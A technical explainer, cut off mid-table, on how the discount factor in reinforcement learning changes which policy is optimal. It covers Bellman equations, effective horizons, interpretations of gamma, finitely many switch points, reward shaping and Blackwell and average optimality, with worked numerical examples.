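# How the discount factor changes which policy is optimal for a fixed reward function

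## Reward functions, policies and the discount factor

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to collect reward. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent looks for behaviour that makes the sum of those numbers large. Most formulations give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. They multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to 1.

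An agent chooses once between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 after k steps, and receives no other rewards. The later reward has a discounted value of 10γᵏ, so waiting is better only if γᵏ exceeds 0.1. This requires γ to be above about 0.794 for a delay of 10 steps, 0.977 for 100 steps and 0.9954 for 500 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 will therefore wait 100 steps but not 500, while an agent with γ = 0.999 will wait in both cases, even though the rewards are the same. Doubling both rewards would not change these choices, because only their ratio matters.

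### The formal model

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with states, actions, transition probabilities P and a reward function R. At step t the agent is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ, receives the reward R(sₜ, aₜ) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ). "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

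Authors differ on whether γ is part of the MDP. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) leaves it out, but notes that many works include it. Changing γ creates a new problem if γ is part of the MDP; otherwise, the problem stays the same and only the measure of success changes. Castro concludes that optimality is relative to γ, so if the same algorithm runs with two discount factors, it is unclear which of the two optimal policies is "better".

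A policy, written π, assigns an action to each state. (Some policies assign probabilities to several actions; the definitions carry over.) The discounted return of one run is the weighted sum of its rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. Transitions can be random, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The value of a policy from a starting state s is the average over that randomness:

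V(π, s) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], with s₀ = s and the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here E stands for the expected value when the agent follows π. The infinite sum has a recursive structure, because everything after the first step is itself a discounted return, one step later. That gives the Bellman equation,

V(π, s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(π, s′), where a = π(s) and the sum is over all next states s′.

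In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of wherever the agent lands.

A policy is optimal for a given γ if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, work with finite MDPs, where at least one such policy always exists and needs to look only at the current state. The optimal value V⋆ satisfies a version of the Bellman equation with a maximum in it:

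V⋆(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V⋆(s′) ].

An optimal policy picks a maximising action in every state. In the choice between 1 now and 10 later, the state where the agent collects the 10 has value 10, the state before it 10γ, the one before that 10γ², and so on back to the start, where the agent compares 1 with 10γᵏ. With k = 10 and the same R and P, waiting is worth 3.49 at γ = 0.9 and 0.28 at γ = 0.7. The two options tie at γ ≈ 0.794, which is a switch point, a discount factor at which the set of optimal policies changes.

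### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum, called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that carry most of the weight in a discounted return. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. An agent is far-sighted when γ is near 1 and myopic when γ is at or near 0. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

Rewards beyond the horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps still count. At these three values of γ, the steps within it carry only about 63 to 65 per cent of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a more precise measure, the ε-effective horizon, which is long enough to include all but a fraction ε of the weight. The table sets ε at 1 per cent and also gives the longest wait, in whole steps, for which a later reward of 10 is still better than taking 1 now.

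| γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Steps carrying 99% of the weight | Longest worthwhile wait for 10 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 2,301 |

A tenfold reward is worth a wait of a little over twice the effective horizon, and a larger reward is worth a longer wait. How far ahead an agent effectively looks therefore depends on the size of the rewards as well as on γ.

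The discount factor γ applies per step, so the length of a step determines how far ahead the agent plans in real time. A γ of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20 steps, which is two seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second and almost three weeks for a system that acts once a day. Making the steps shorter without changing γ therefore shortens the agent's effective horizon in real time.

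### What the discount factor can stand for

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* lists three interpretations of γ: an interest rate, a probability of living another step, and a mathematical trick that bounds the infinite sum. A fourth is a preference for earlier reward, which is the closest to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1937 discounted-utility model. These interpretations share one formula but justify different values of γ, and some do not justify discounting the designer's real aim at all.

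As a time preference, γ reflects what someone wants, such as a designer who wants the agent to reach a goal soon. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded only when it reaches a goal. Without discounting, the agent has no incentive to hurry, because it gets the same reward whenever it arrives. With γ below 1, every wasted step reduces the discounted value of that reward.

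The discount factor can also be read in terms of an interest rate. If money grows at a rate i per step, one unit received a step from now is worth 1/(1+i) today. Setting γ equal to 1/(1+i) gives i = (1−γ)/γ. A γ of 0.99 therefore corresponds to an interest rate of about 1 per cent per step, and a γ of 0.9 to about 11 per cent.

The survival reading takes a short derivation. Suppose that rewards carry no discount at all, but that after every step the process continues with probability γ and otherwise stops for good, whatever the agent has done. The agent collects the reward at step t only if the process has survived t such draws, and the chance of that is γ × γ × … × γ = γᵗ. The expected undiscounted total is therefore

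E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

which is exactly the discounted value of the same policy in a process that never stops. Since this holds for every policy, the two descriptions rank all policies identically and have the same optimal ones. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, state the identity in terms of a random stopping time with a geometric distribution. The mean of that distribution is 1/(1−γ), so on this reading the effective horizon is the expected lifetime. The spread is wide: at γ = 0.99 the standard deviation is also almost 100 steps.

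If γ is taken literally as the probability that a process survives each step, an engineer can calculate it from how long the process is likely to last, and the answer is often very close to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of a process with one decision per hour and a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is 175,200 hours, and solving γ¹⁷⁵²⁰⁰ = 0.7 gives γ ≈ 0.999998. By contrast, a γ of 0.99 would mean that the operators expect to lose the plant in about four days.

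Discounting by γ is equivalent to continuing with probability γ at each step only if that probability is the same in every state and after every action. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant γ may be inaccurate when the probability varies. If a robot breaks down more often on stairs, for example, that risk belongs in the transition probabilities, where the agent can learn to avoid it. The risk also has to be known. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) write the continuation probability as γ = e^(−λ), where λ is the hazard rate, the risk per unit of time. If the agent is unsure of λ and averages over an exponential distribution of possible values, the weight on a reward at delay t becomes 1/(1+κt), where κ is the average hazard rate. This is hyperbolic discounting, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out,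 and it doesn't match γᵗ for any γ.

On the last reading, γ is a mathematical convenience rather than a description of the world or of anyone's wishes. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, no discounted return can exceed r_max/(1−γ), so policies that run forever can be compared. Discounting also makes the Bellman equation easy to solve. Value iteration, the basic method, starts from any guess at V⋆ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation to it. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to V⋆. The error is guaranteed to fall to 1 per cent of its starting size within 44 passes at γ = 0.9 and within 4,603 at γ = 0.999. When the agent has to learn from samples, a lower γ also reduces the variance of its estimates, because distant and noisy rewards count for less. However, it biases the estimates, because they leave out part of what happens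 later.

Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting "inherent" when it is part of the environment's description, as with interest or mortality, and "artificial" when the designer adds it to make the mathematics or the learning work. If γ is the chance of surviving each step, changing it changes the environment, so a different policy can naturally be optimal. The optimal policy also depends on an artificial γ, even though γ was not part of the designer's aim.

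Researchers also dispute whether a constant discount factor can capture a rational agent's preferences. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives a form of utility from seven axioms of rational choice. In this form, the discount factor may vary with the state and action, and may exceed 1 at some steps as long as there is discounting in the long run. The paper also shows that an MDP with a fixed γ below 1 can still reproduce the utility of the optimal policy, but not of every worse policy.

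### Objective, algorithm and evaluation

A reinforcement-learning project can have a discount or a horizon in its stated objective, in its learning algorithm and in the standard used to judge the finished policy. People often use the same symbol for all three, or no symbol at all.

The objective is the quantity that the agent should maximise, and it need not be a discounted return. Kaelbling and colleagues compare discounted return with the total reward over a fixed number of steps and with the long-run average reward per step, in a small environment where the agent makes one choice among three paths. The first path soon gives a reward of 2 per step, the second gives 10 per step after a longer delay, and the third gives 11 per step after one more step of delay. Over five steps the total rewards are 6, 0 and 0, so the first path is best. With γ = 0.9 the discounted returns are 16.2, 59.0 and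 58.5, so the second is narrowly best, but with γ = 0.2 the first is best again. The third has the highest long-run average. A policy that maximises this average is called average-optimal, but the criterion ignores any reward that the agent collects only in a finite opening stretch. Blackwell-optimal policies, which are optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1, also take those early rewards into account.

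In practice, the algorithm usually uses a different discount from the one in the objective. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, examine methods that train an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate their value. They separate the discount in the objective from the discounts in the actor's and the critic's updates. The theory they start from requires all three to be equal, but practitioners usually leave the actor's update undiscounted, give the critic a γ below 1, and report undiscounted return. They trained PPO, a widely used algorithm of this type, on simulated robots with critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. Although the goal was undiscounted reward, the best critic discount was always below 1. They attribute this partly to lower variance and partly to the neural network learning useful features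 more easily when it has to predict less of the future. They note that it was still an open problem what the mismatched update optimises.

A γ of 0.99 in a published list of settings may have been chosen only because it made training work, not because anyone wanted the agent to give future rewards less weight. Either way, it can affect the trained policy. The robot tasks in these experiments run for at most 1,000 steps, and at γ = 0.99 a reward at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004 in a value estimate made at the start.

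The third place is the evaluation criterion. On the Atari benchmark games, researchers report the undiscounted score per episode, up to a limit on episode length. Castro observes that most agents are optimising a different objective. He thinks the difference may be desirable as a test condition but deserves more thought, and he recommends that papers state the training and evaluation discounts separately. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that if experimenters stopped each test run at random with probability 1−γ per step, the average undiscounted score would converge on the discounted value, by the equivalence above. Experimenters typically stop at a fixed step instead, so the average score generally doesn't converge on that value. There are provable bounds on how much a policy can lose when it is trained under one criterion and evaluated under another.

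### Why a constant γ gives stable plans

Someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days may, a month later, prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this example of a preference that reverses merely because time has passed. Hyperbolic discounting can produce such a reversal, but a constant γ cannot, because the later of two rewards one day apart always carries γ times the weight of the earlier one, however far off they are. An agent with a constant γ therefore has no reason to revise a plan unless it learns something new. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ, is the only discount rule based solely on delay that has this property.

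An agent whose plans are not consistent over time can do badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can stop for a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. If it always plans over a horizon of two steps, it decides to move on once and then take the 2/3. One step later, it decides to move on again for the 3/4, and it keeps postponing this way without ever collecting a reward. With a constant γ of 0.9, the best plan is to move on twice and take the 3/4, and the agent still prefers to stop when it gets there because its γ has not changed. An agent with a constant γ of 0.5 would also be consistent, but it would take the 1/2 immediately.

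## When a change of discount factor changes the best policy

An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 later switches its choice at one value of γ. Larger problems can have many such switch points or none, but the number of switch points is always finite if there are finitely many states and actions.

### Why switch points are finite in number

A fixed policy satisfies one Bellman equation per state. Together they form a system of linear equations,

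(I − γP) v = r

where v lists the policy's value from each state, r lists the rewards it earns there, P is the matrix of its transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix. For any γ below 1 the system has exactly one solution. Cramer's rule, a formula from linear algebra, gives each entry of v as one determinant divided by another. Each entry of I − γP is a constant or a linear expression in γ, so both determinants are polynomials in γ. The value of a policy from a given state is therefore a rational function of γ, which means a ratio of two polynomials.

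Suppose an agent chooses once between two machines. One pays 3 per step but has a 10 per cent chance of breaking for good after each step. Its value v satisfies v = 3 + 0.9γv, so v = 3/(1−0.9γ). The other pays 2 per step and never breaks, so it is worth 2/(1−γ). Subtracting the second value from the first gives

(1 − 1.2γ) / [(1 − 0.9γ)(1 − γ)]

which is zero only at γ = 5/6. Below that the fragile machine is better, and above it the sturdy one is.

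Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the general argument, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell's 1962 work. The difference between two policies' values from a given state is again a rational function of γ, so it is zero only where its numerator is zero. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so the two policies either have the same value from that state at every γ or tie at finitely many values of γ. A finite MDP has finitely many states and finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so there are finitely many ties in all. Because the values vary continuously with γ, one policy cannot overtake another without a tie, so the set of optimal policies can change only at a tie.

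*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 doctoral dissertation, shows that from a given state in an MDP with |S| states, two policies whose values are not identical for all γ tie at most 2|S| − 1 times for γ between 0 and 1. With 10 states, that is at most 19 ties. The resulting limit on switch points for a whole MDP is far looser, because 10 states with two actions each allow 1,024 policies and more than half a million pairs. Turner conjectures, but does not prove, that the true limits are |S| − 1 ties per pair and a total number of switch points that grows no faster than the square of |S|.

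The argument depends on the MDP being finite. Lattimore and Hutter's stopping problem has infinitely many switch points because it has infinitely many states. The agent can take a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. Waiting for 2/3 becomes worthwhile at γ = 3/4, waiting for 3/4 at γ = 8/9, waiting for 4/5 at γ = 15/16, and so on for each later reward.

### What happens at the boundaries

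Feinberg and He (2026) state the general result for finite MDPs in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, and describe it as well known. Finitely many points, which they call irregular, divide the range of γ from 0 up to 1 into open intervals. The set of optimal policies stays the same within each interval and changes at each irregular point. The optimal value is still a continuous function of γ, with one rational formula on each interval. The policies that are optimal on the last interval, which runs up to γ = 1, are the Blackwell-optimal ones.

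Any policy that is optimal just below or just above a switch point is also optimal at the switch point. A policy's value and the optimal value both vary continuously with γ, so if they are equal all the way up to the point from one side, they are also equal at the point. For example, both machines are optimal at γ = 5/6.

Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, call a switch point a break point when the set of optimal policies on one side differs from the set on the other. These two sets have no policy in common. If one policy were optimal on both sides, any other policy optimal on either side would have the same value as the first throughout an interval on that side. Each policy's value is a rational function of the discount factor, and two rational functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere. The other policy would therefore be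 optimal on both sides too, and the sets would be the same.

At a touching point, a policy is optimal at a single value of γ and worse on either side. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's example, one action gives an immediate reward of 1, and another gives rewards of 0, 8/3 and −16/9 in successive steps. The second action's discounted value is (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which reaches its maximum of 1 at γ = 3/4, so it ties with the first action there and is worse at every other γ. A touching point counts as a switch point because the set of optimal policies gains a member there, but an agent that always takes the immediate reward has no reason to change its behaviour.

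Turner proves that if the reward function is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, a γ chosen in advance has zero probability of being exactly a switch point. A γ such as 0.99 can still be close to a switch point, though. The policies on either side then have almost the same value, so choosing the wrong one loses little value, but it is harder to compute which one is right. For every γ, value iteration, the repeated application of the Bellman equation, produces only optimal policies after some finite number of passes. Feinberg and He show that this number stays bounded on any closed interval without a switch point but can grow without limit near a switch point. They suggest that a small shift in γ may help when convergence is slow. Such a shift leaves the optimal policies unchanged provided it doesn't cross a switch point.

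### Less reward now for more later

Whether γ can affect the optimal policy depends partly on the layout of the environment. Turner considers deterministic environments, where each action leads to one known state, and attaches rewards to states rather than actions. The dissertation's informal summary is that the optimal policy can change with γ if and only if some choice of rewards would make the agent choose between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one.

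The full condition, Theorem F.128, is more exact. Let Ch(s) be the set of states that the agent can reach from s in one step. There is a reward function whose optimal action at s₀ changes with γ if and only if there are states s₁ and s₁′ in Ch(s₀), and a state s₂′ that is in Ch(s₁′) but not in Ch(s₁), such that

s₂′ ∉ Ch(s₀), or else both s₁ ∉ Ch(s₁) and s₁′ ∉ Ch(s₁).

Here s₁ is the state with the larger immediate reward, s₁′ is a less rewarding first stop, and s₂′ is a state the agent can reach from s₁′. The state s₂′ must not be in Ch(s₁), because otherwise the agent could take the immediate reward at s₁ and then continue to the later one at s₂′, with no trade-off. If the agent also cannot step directly from s₀ to s₂′, it has to go through a less rewarding stop to get there in two steps, and these conditions are enough for the best policy to switch.

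If the agent can go directly to s₂′, a switch requires that it can neither stay at s₁ nor step from s₁ to s₁′. To see why, suppose that it can stay at s₁ and that, at some γ, the best path goes through s₁′ even though s₁′ has a lower reward than s₁. Staying at s₁ forever would be worth R(s₁)/(1−γ), and this cannot exceed the value V(s₁′) of the best path. Hence R(s₁) ≤ (1−γ)V(s₁′). Since R(s₁′) is smaller than R(s₁),

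V(s₁′) = R(s₁′) + γV(s₂′) < (1−γ)V(s₁′) + γV(s₂′)

and this simplifies to V(s₁′) < V(s₂′). The agent would do better to go directly to s₂′, so the path through s₁′ was not the best after all. The same inequality rules out a switch if the agent can step from s₁ to s₁′.

A fork with two paths meets the condition. The left path gives a reward of a and then e at every later step. The right path gives b, then c, and then e at every later step. Most of the rewards cancel, and the left path's value minus the right path's value, counted from the first stop, is

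(a − b) − γ(c − e).

With a = 3, b = 1, c = 5 and e = 0, the agent should go left below γ = 0.4 and right above it.

Turner notes that most deterministic environments meet the condition easily, but the theorem establishes only that some reward function has a switch, not that a given one does. At the fork, if a is greater than b and e is greater than c, the left path is better at every γ. A switch point exists only when a − b and c − e have the same sign and a − b is smaller in absolute value. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, this happens with probability 1/4. The fork is therefore a counterexample to the dissertation's conjecture that if some reward function has a switch point in an environment, almost all of them do. For stochastic environments, Turner conjectures that a similar condition exists but does not give one.

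### When γ makes no difference

In some problems the same policies are optimal at every γ between 0 and 1. The simplest example is a constant reward, which makes all policies equally good. A more useful example is a deterministic environment in which only one state has a positive reward. An agent that takes d steps to reach that state gets γᵈ times what the state is worth on arrival. Since γᵈ shrinks as d grows, the shortest route is optimal whether γ is 0.5 or 0.999, although the value of that route can be very different.

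The result also holds if several states have the same higher reward, all other states have the same lower reward, and the agent can stay in any of the higher-reward states indefinitely. The best policy is then to go to the nearest of these states and stay there.

Turner also points out that multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them neither creates nor removes a switch point. Adding a constant b raises the value of every policy by the same amount, b/(1−γ), provided the agent receives the constant at every step forever. If the task ends when the agent reaches a goal, a positive constant rewards it for taking longer.

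Reversing the sign of the rewards, however, can make the best policy depend on γ when it did not before, and Turner gives an example. In a simple case, state A is one step away, and the agent may either stay there or leave for a safe state with no reward. State B is three steps away by another route, and the agent can never leave it. If both give a reward of 1 per step, the agent should go to A and stay, whatever γ is. If both instead give a penalty of 1 per step, the total discounted penalty is γ for passing through A and γ³/(1−γ) for going to B. The agent should then go through A only if γ is above about 0.618. At a lower γ it should go to B, where the penalty starts later but is permanent.

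### Speed against safety

The shortest-route rule also fails when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a single reward of 1 lies at the end of two routes. One takes 10 steps and always succeeds. The other takes 5 steps and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and an agent that fails gets nothing and cannot try again. The safe route is worth γ¹⁰ and the risky one 0.8γ⁵, so the risky route is better when

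γ⁵ < 0.8, or γ < 0.8^(1/5) ≈ 0.956.

At γ = 0.9, the risky route is worth 0.47 and the safe route 0.35, so the risky route is optimal. At γ = 0.99, the values are 0.76 and 0.90, so the safe route is optimal. An agent with γ = 0.95 still takes the risky route, even though its effective horizon is 20 steps, twice the length of the safe route.

More generally, a shortcut that saves d steps and succeeds with probability p is better when γ is below p^(1/d). For example, if the shortcut saves one step and succeeds half the time, the best policy switches at γ = 1/2. Turner's example, which has the same odds and switch point, shows that a single rewarded state no longer makes γ irrelevant when transitions are random.

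The survival reading of γ explains why the agent prefers the shortcut. If the process has a 5 per cent chance of ending at each step, the agent completes the 10-step route about 60 per cent of the time, whereas it completes the 5-step shortcut and succeeds about 62 per cent of the time. If γ is only a convenience for training, no such risk exists, and an agent with γ = 0.95 gives up a fifth of its successes to save five steps that the designer may not care about.

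The shortcut is risky in the long run because failure is final. If a failed attempt merely returned the agent to the start, the risky route would be worth v = γ⁵(0.8 + 0.2v), which gives v = 0.8γ⁵/(1 − 0.2γ⁵). This is greater than the safe route's γ¹⁰ at every γ between 0 and 1, so there would be no switch point. The agent would eventually succeed on either route, and the short route would take 6.25 steps on average, including repeats.

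### Preferences can reverse more than once

In the examples so far, raising γ moves the agent from the quicker option to the slower one, and it never moves back. This is not a general rule. Suppose one action pays 90 at once, and another pays 81 at once, 28 on the next step and −20 on the step after that. The advantage of the three payments over the single one is

−9 + 28γ − 20γ² = −(2γ − 1)(10γ − 9).

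Suppose an agent can take either a single reward of 90 now or rewards of 81, 28 and −20 over three consecutive steps, starting now. The sequence has the higher discounted return only when γ is between 0.5 and 0.9. Below 0.5, the agent takes the 90 because the later rewards are discounted too heavily to make up for the lower first reward. Between 0.5 and 0.9, the 28 makes up for the lower first reward, and the loss of 20 is discounted more than the 28 because it comes a step later. Above 0.9, nearly all of the loss counts, and the agent takes the 90 again because the three rewards add up to only 89 even without discounting.

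The same policy is therefore optimal at low and high discount factors, but not between the switch points at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. An experimenter who tests γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.99 and finds the same policy cannot conclude that it is optimal at the values in between. The same effect occurs in investment appraisal, where a project with costs at both the beginning and the end can have two internal rates of return. Interpreted as interest rates, the two switch points correspond to 100 per cent and about 11 per cent per step.

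The difference in value between the two options is a polynomial in the discount factor, whose coefficients are the differences between their rewards at each step. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes, so the preferred option can switch at most that many times as the discount factor rises. Here the differences are −9, 28 and −20, so the sign changes twice and there can be at most two switches. If one option gives less reward than the other up to some step and more from then on, the sign changes once, so there can be at most one switch.

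Grand-Clément and Petrik show that there is no general limit on the number of reversals. Their Theorem 3.7 states that for any even number of switch points, at any positions between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which two policies alternate as the only optimal one on the successive intervals. In their example, the agent chooses once between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. The second leads through a chain of states with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, so its value is r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …, a polynomial whose coefficients can be chosen freely. Lagrange interpolation, a standard method for finding a polynomial that passes through given points, gives coefficients that make this polynomial equal to 1 at every chosen switch point and to 0.9 at γ = 0. The polynomial crosses 1 at each switch point and nowhere else.

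For the best policy to switch at discount factors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the chain's rewards must be about 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. The chain is better between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, and the immediate reward of 1 is better elsewhere.

The theorem concerns which policy is exactly optimal, not how much better it is than the alternatives. In this example the chain's advantage peaks at about 0.42 per cent of the value of the immediate reward, although the chain has individual rewards as large as 5. Each extra pair of reversals needs two more states and a carefully chosen sequence of gains and losses. The construction shows that raising γ does not always move behaviour in one direction, but it does not show that repeated reversals are common in ordinary tasks.

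### Cancelling a change of γ by rewriting the reward

All of these switches occur with a fixed reward function. If the designer can also change the rewards, the optimal policy can stay the same when γ changes. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves this in Proposition E.30 with a construction that works for any finite MDP and any two discount factors between 0 and 1.

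With rewards on states, rearranging the Bellman equation at the original γ gives the reward in terms of the optimal value:

R(s) = V⋆(s) − γ · max over a of E[V⋆(s′)].

The construction keeps V⋆ as it is and replaces γ with the new discount factor γ′:

R′(s) = V⋆(s) − γ′ · max over a of E[V⋆(s′)].

V⋆ satisfies, by design, the Bellman equation for the reward R′ and the discount factor γ′. That equation has only one solution, so V⋆ is also the optimal value function of the new problem. In both problems the optimal actions are those that lead to the highest expected V⋆, so the two problems have the same optimal policies.

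Subtracting the two formulas shows what the new reward adds:

R′(s) = R(s) + (γ − γ′) · max over a of E[V⋆(s′)].

Suppose an agent can either go to a state with a reward of 1 and finish, or pass through four waiting states to a goal with a reward of 10. At γ = 0.9, the first waiting state is worth 6.56, so the agent should wait. At γ′ = 0.5, it is worth only 0.625, so the agent should take the reward of 1. The table gives the rewards that make waiting optimal at γ′ = 0.5. Because γ′ is lower than γ, these rewards give the agent part of its future value in advance at every step.

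| State | Original reward | V⋆ at γ = 0.9 | Rewritten reward for γ′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5.90 | 2.62 |
| Quick reward | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Waiting state 1 | 0 | 6.56 | 2.92 |
| Waiting state 2 | 0 | 7.29 | 3.24 |
| Waiting state 3 | 0 | 8.10 | 3.60 |
| Waiting state 4 | 0 | 9.00 | 4.00 |
| Goal | 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

With the rewritten rewards, an agent with γ′ = 0.5 again values the first waiting state at 6.56 and chooses to wait. It acts like a far-sighted agent because it now receives rewards while it waits.

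This construction has a practical drawback, because computing R′ requires V⋆, and finding V⋆ means solving the original problem first. It also preserves only the optimal policies and their values. Other policies generally have different values in the new problem, so an agent that has not finished learning may behave differently.

The result matters more for what one can infer from behaviour. An observer who doesn't know an optimal agent's rewards and sees it wait for the goal cannot tell whether it is far-sighted and cares only about the goal or short-sighted and earns something at each step. Turner and colleagues use the construction to show that if a policy's pattern of visits to states is the single best one for some reward function at one γ, then for every other γ between 0 and 1 there is also a reward function, possibly a different one, that makes it the single best. Changing γ alone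 therefore does not rule out any such behaviour, but it changes which reward functions lead to it, which matters for theorems that average over many reward functions.

### Reward shaping depends on γ

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. Done carelessly, this changes the optimal policy. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form that does not, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′ the agent receives an additional

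γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, almost all the terms in these additions cancel. The first step contributes −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁), the second contributes −γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every policy and does not change how the policies rank.

The cancellation works because the γ in the shaping formula is the same as the γ in the return. If the agent discounts by γ′ instead, the additions sum to

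−Φ(s₀) + (γ − γ′) · [Φ(s₁) + γ′Φ(s₂) + γ′²Φ(s₃) + …]

and the part in brackets depends on which states the agent visits. An agent with γ′ below γ gets a net bonus for spending time in states with a high potential. If γ′ is above γ, it gets a net penalty instead.

The distortion can be large. Suppose the designer builds the shaping for γ = 0.9 and the agent starts in a state with a potential of 0. The agent can either collect a real reward of 5 and finish in a state with a potential of 0, or move to a state with a potential of 10, where it stays forever and earns no real reward. Moving to the high-potential state brings a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and each later step there brings 9 − 10 = −1. When the agent trains with γ′ = 0.9, the discounted shaping rewards sum to zero, so it takes the 5. At γ′ = 0.5 they sum to 8, so the agent chooses the state with no real reward. At γ′ = 0.99 they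 sum to −90, so the agent would avoid that state even if entering it earned a real reward of 80. Without shaping, the agent would take the 5 at all three values of γ′. A designer who changes the training discount after writing the shaping rewards therefore has to recompute them to keep the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

A mismatch does no harm if the potential Φ is V⋆, the optimal value at the designer's γ. The expected shaped reward for an action is then R(s, a) + γE[V⋆(s′)] − V⋆(s). By the Bellman equation, this is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. An agent can therefore find the designer's optimal policy with any γ′, even γ′ = 0, because each suboptimal action immediately lowers its expected reward. Like the rewritten reward R′, this potential requires knowing the solution in advance. If the designer has only an estimate of V⋆, the guarantee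 no longer holds, and errors in the estimate may mislead an agent with a different γ′.

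## Which policies stay best as the discount factor approaches one

A finite MDP has finitely many switch points, so any policy that is optimal just above the last one stays optimal as γ approaches 1. Every finite MDP therefore has at least one Blackwell-optimal policy, as David Blackwell proved in 1962.

Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that all Blackwell-optimal policies have the same value at every γ, including low ones, because their values are rational functions of γ that coincide above the last switch point. It therefore makes no difference which one the agent follows, and a designer who cares about the distant future but has no particular γ in mind can aim for any of them. However, it is hard to know how close to 1 γ has to be before maximising the discounted return produces a Blackwell-optimal policy.

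### Long-run average and early reward

The long-run average reward of a policy is its expected total reward over T steps, divided by T, in the limit as T grows. It is also the limit of (1−γ)V(π, s) as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by 1−γ turns the discounted return into a weighted average of the rewards, and a higher γ spreads the weights over more steps.

A Blackwell-optimal policy is always average-optimal. If some other policy had a higher long-run average, its (1−γ)V would also be higher for every γ close enough to 1, so the original policy would not be Blackwell-optimal.

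An average-optimal policy need not be Blackwell-optimal. Suppose two policies both earn 1 per step from the second step onwards, but one earns 2 on the first step and the other earns nothing. Both have a long-run average of 1, so both are average-optimal if no policy has a higher average. The policy with the early reward has a discounted value that is 2 higher at every γ, so only that policy can be Blackwell-optimal.

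The long-run average is least useful in tasks that end. Researchers usually model such a task with a final state where the agent receives zero reward forever. As Dewanto and Gallagher note, every policy then has an average of zero. In chess, a policy that always loses and one that always wins would both be average-optimal.

### The criteria in between

For γ near 1, the value of a policy from a given state has the form

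V = g/(1−γ) + h + (terms that vanish as γ approaches 1).

Here g is the long-run average reward, and the bias h is roughly the total amount by which the rewards exceed that average over the whole run. Policies with the same g can differ in h, and policies with the same g and h can still differ in the terms that vanish as the discount factor approaches one.

In 1969 Arthur Veinott turned this into a ladder of criteria. A policy π is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy π′ and every starting state,

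lim (as γ → 1) of [V(π, s) − V(π′, s)] / (1−γ)ⁿ ≥ 0.

The criteria start at n = −1, where the formula multiplies the difference in value by 1−γ. In the limit, only the difference between the long-run averages remains, so this criterion is average optimality. At n = 0, the formula compares the biases of policies with the same average. Higher values of n magnify differences that shrink to zero as γ approaches 1.

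Suppose an agent chooses once among four plans.

| Plan | Rewards | Discounted value | First criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0, 0, 0, … | 10 | n = −1 |
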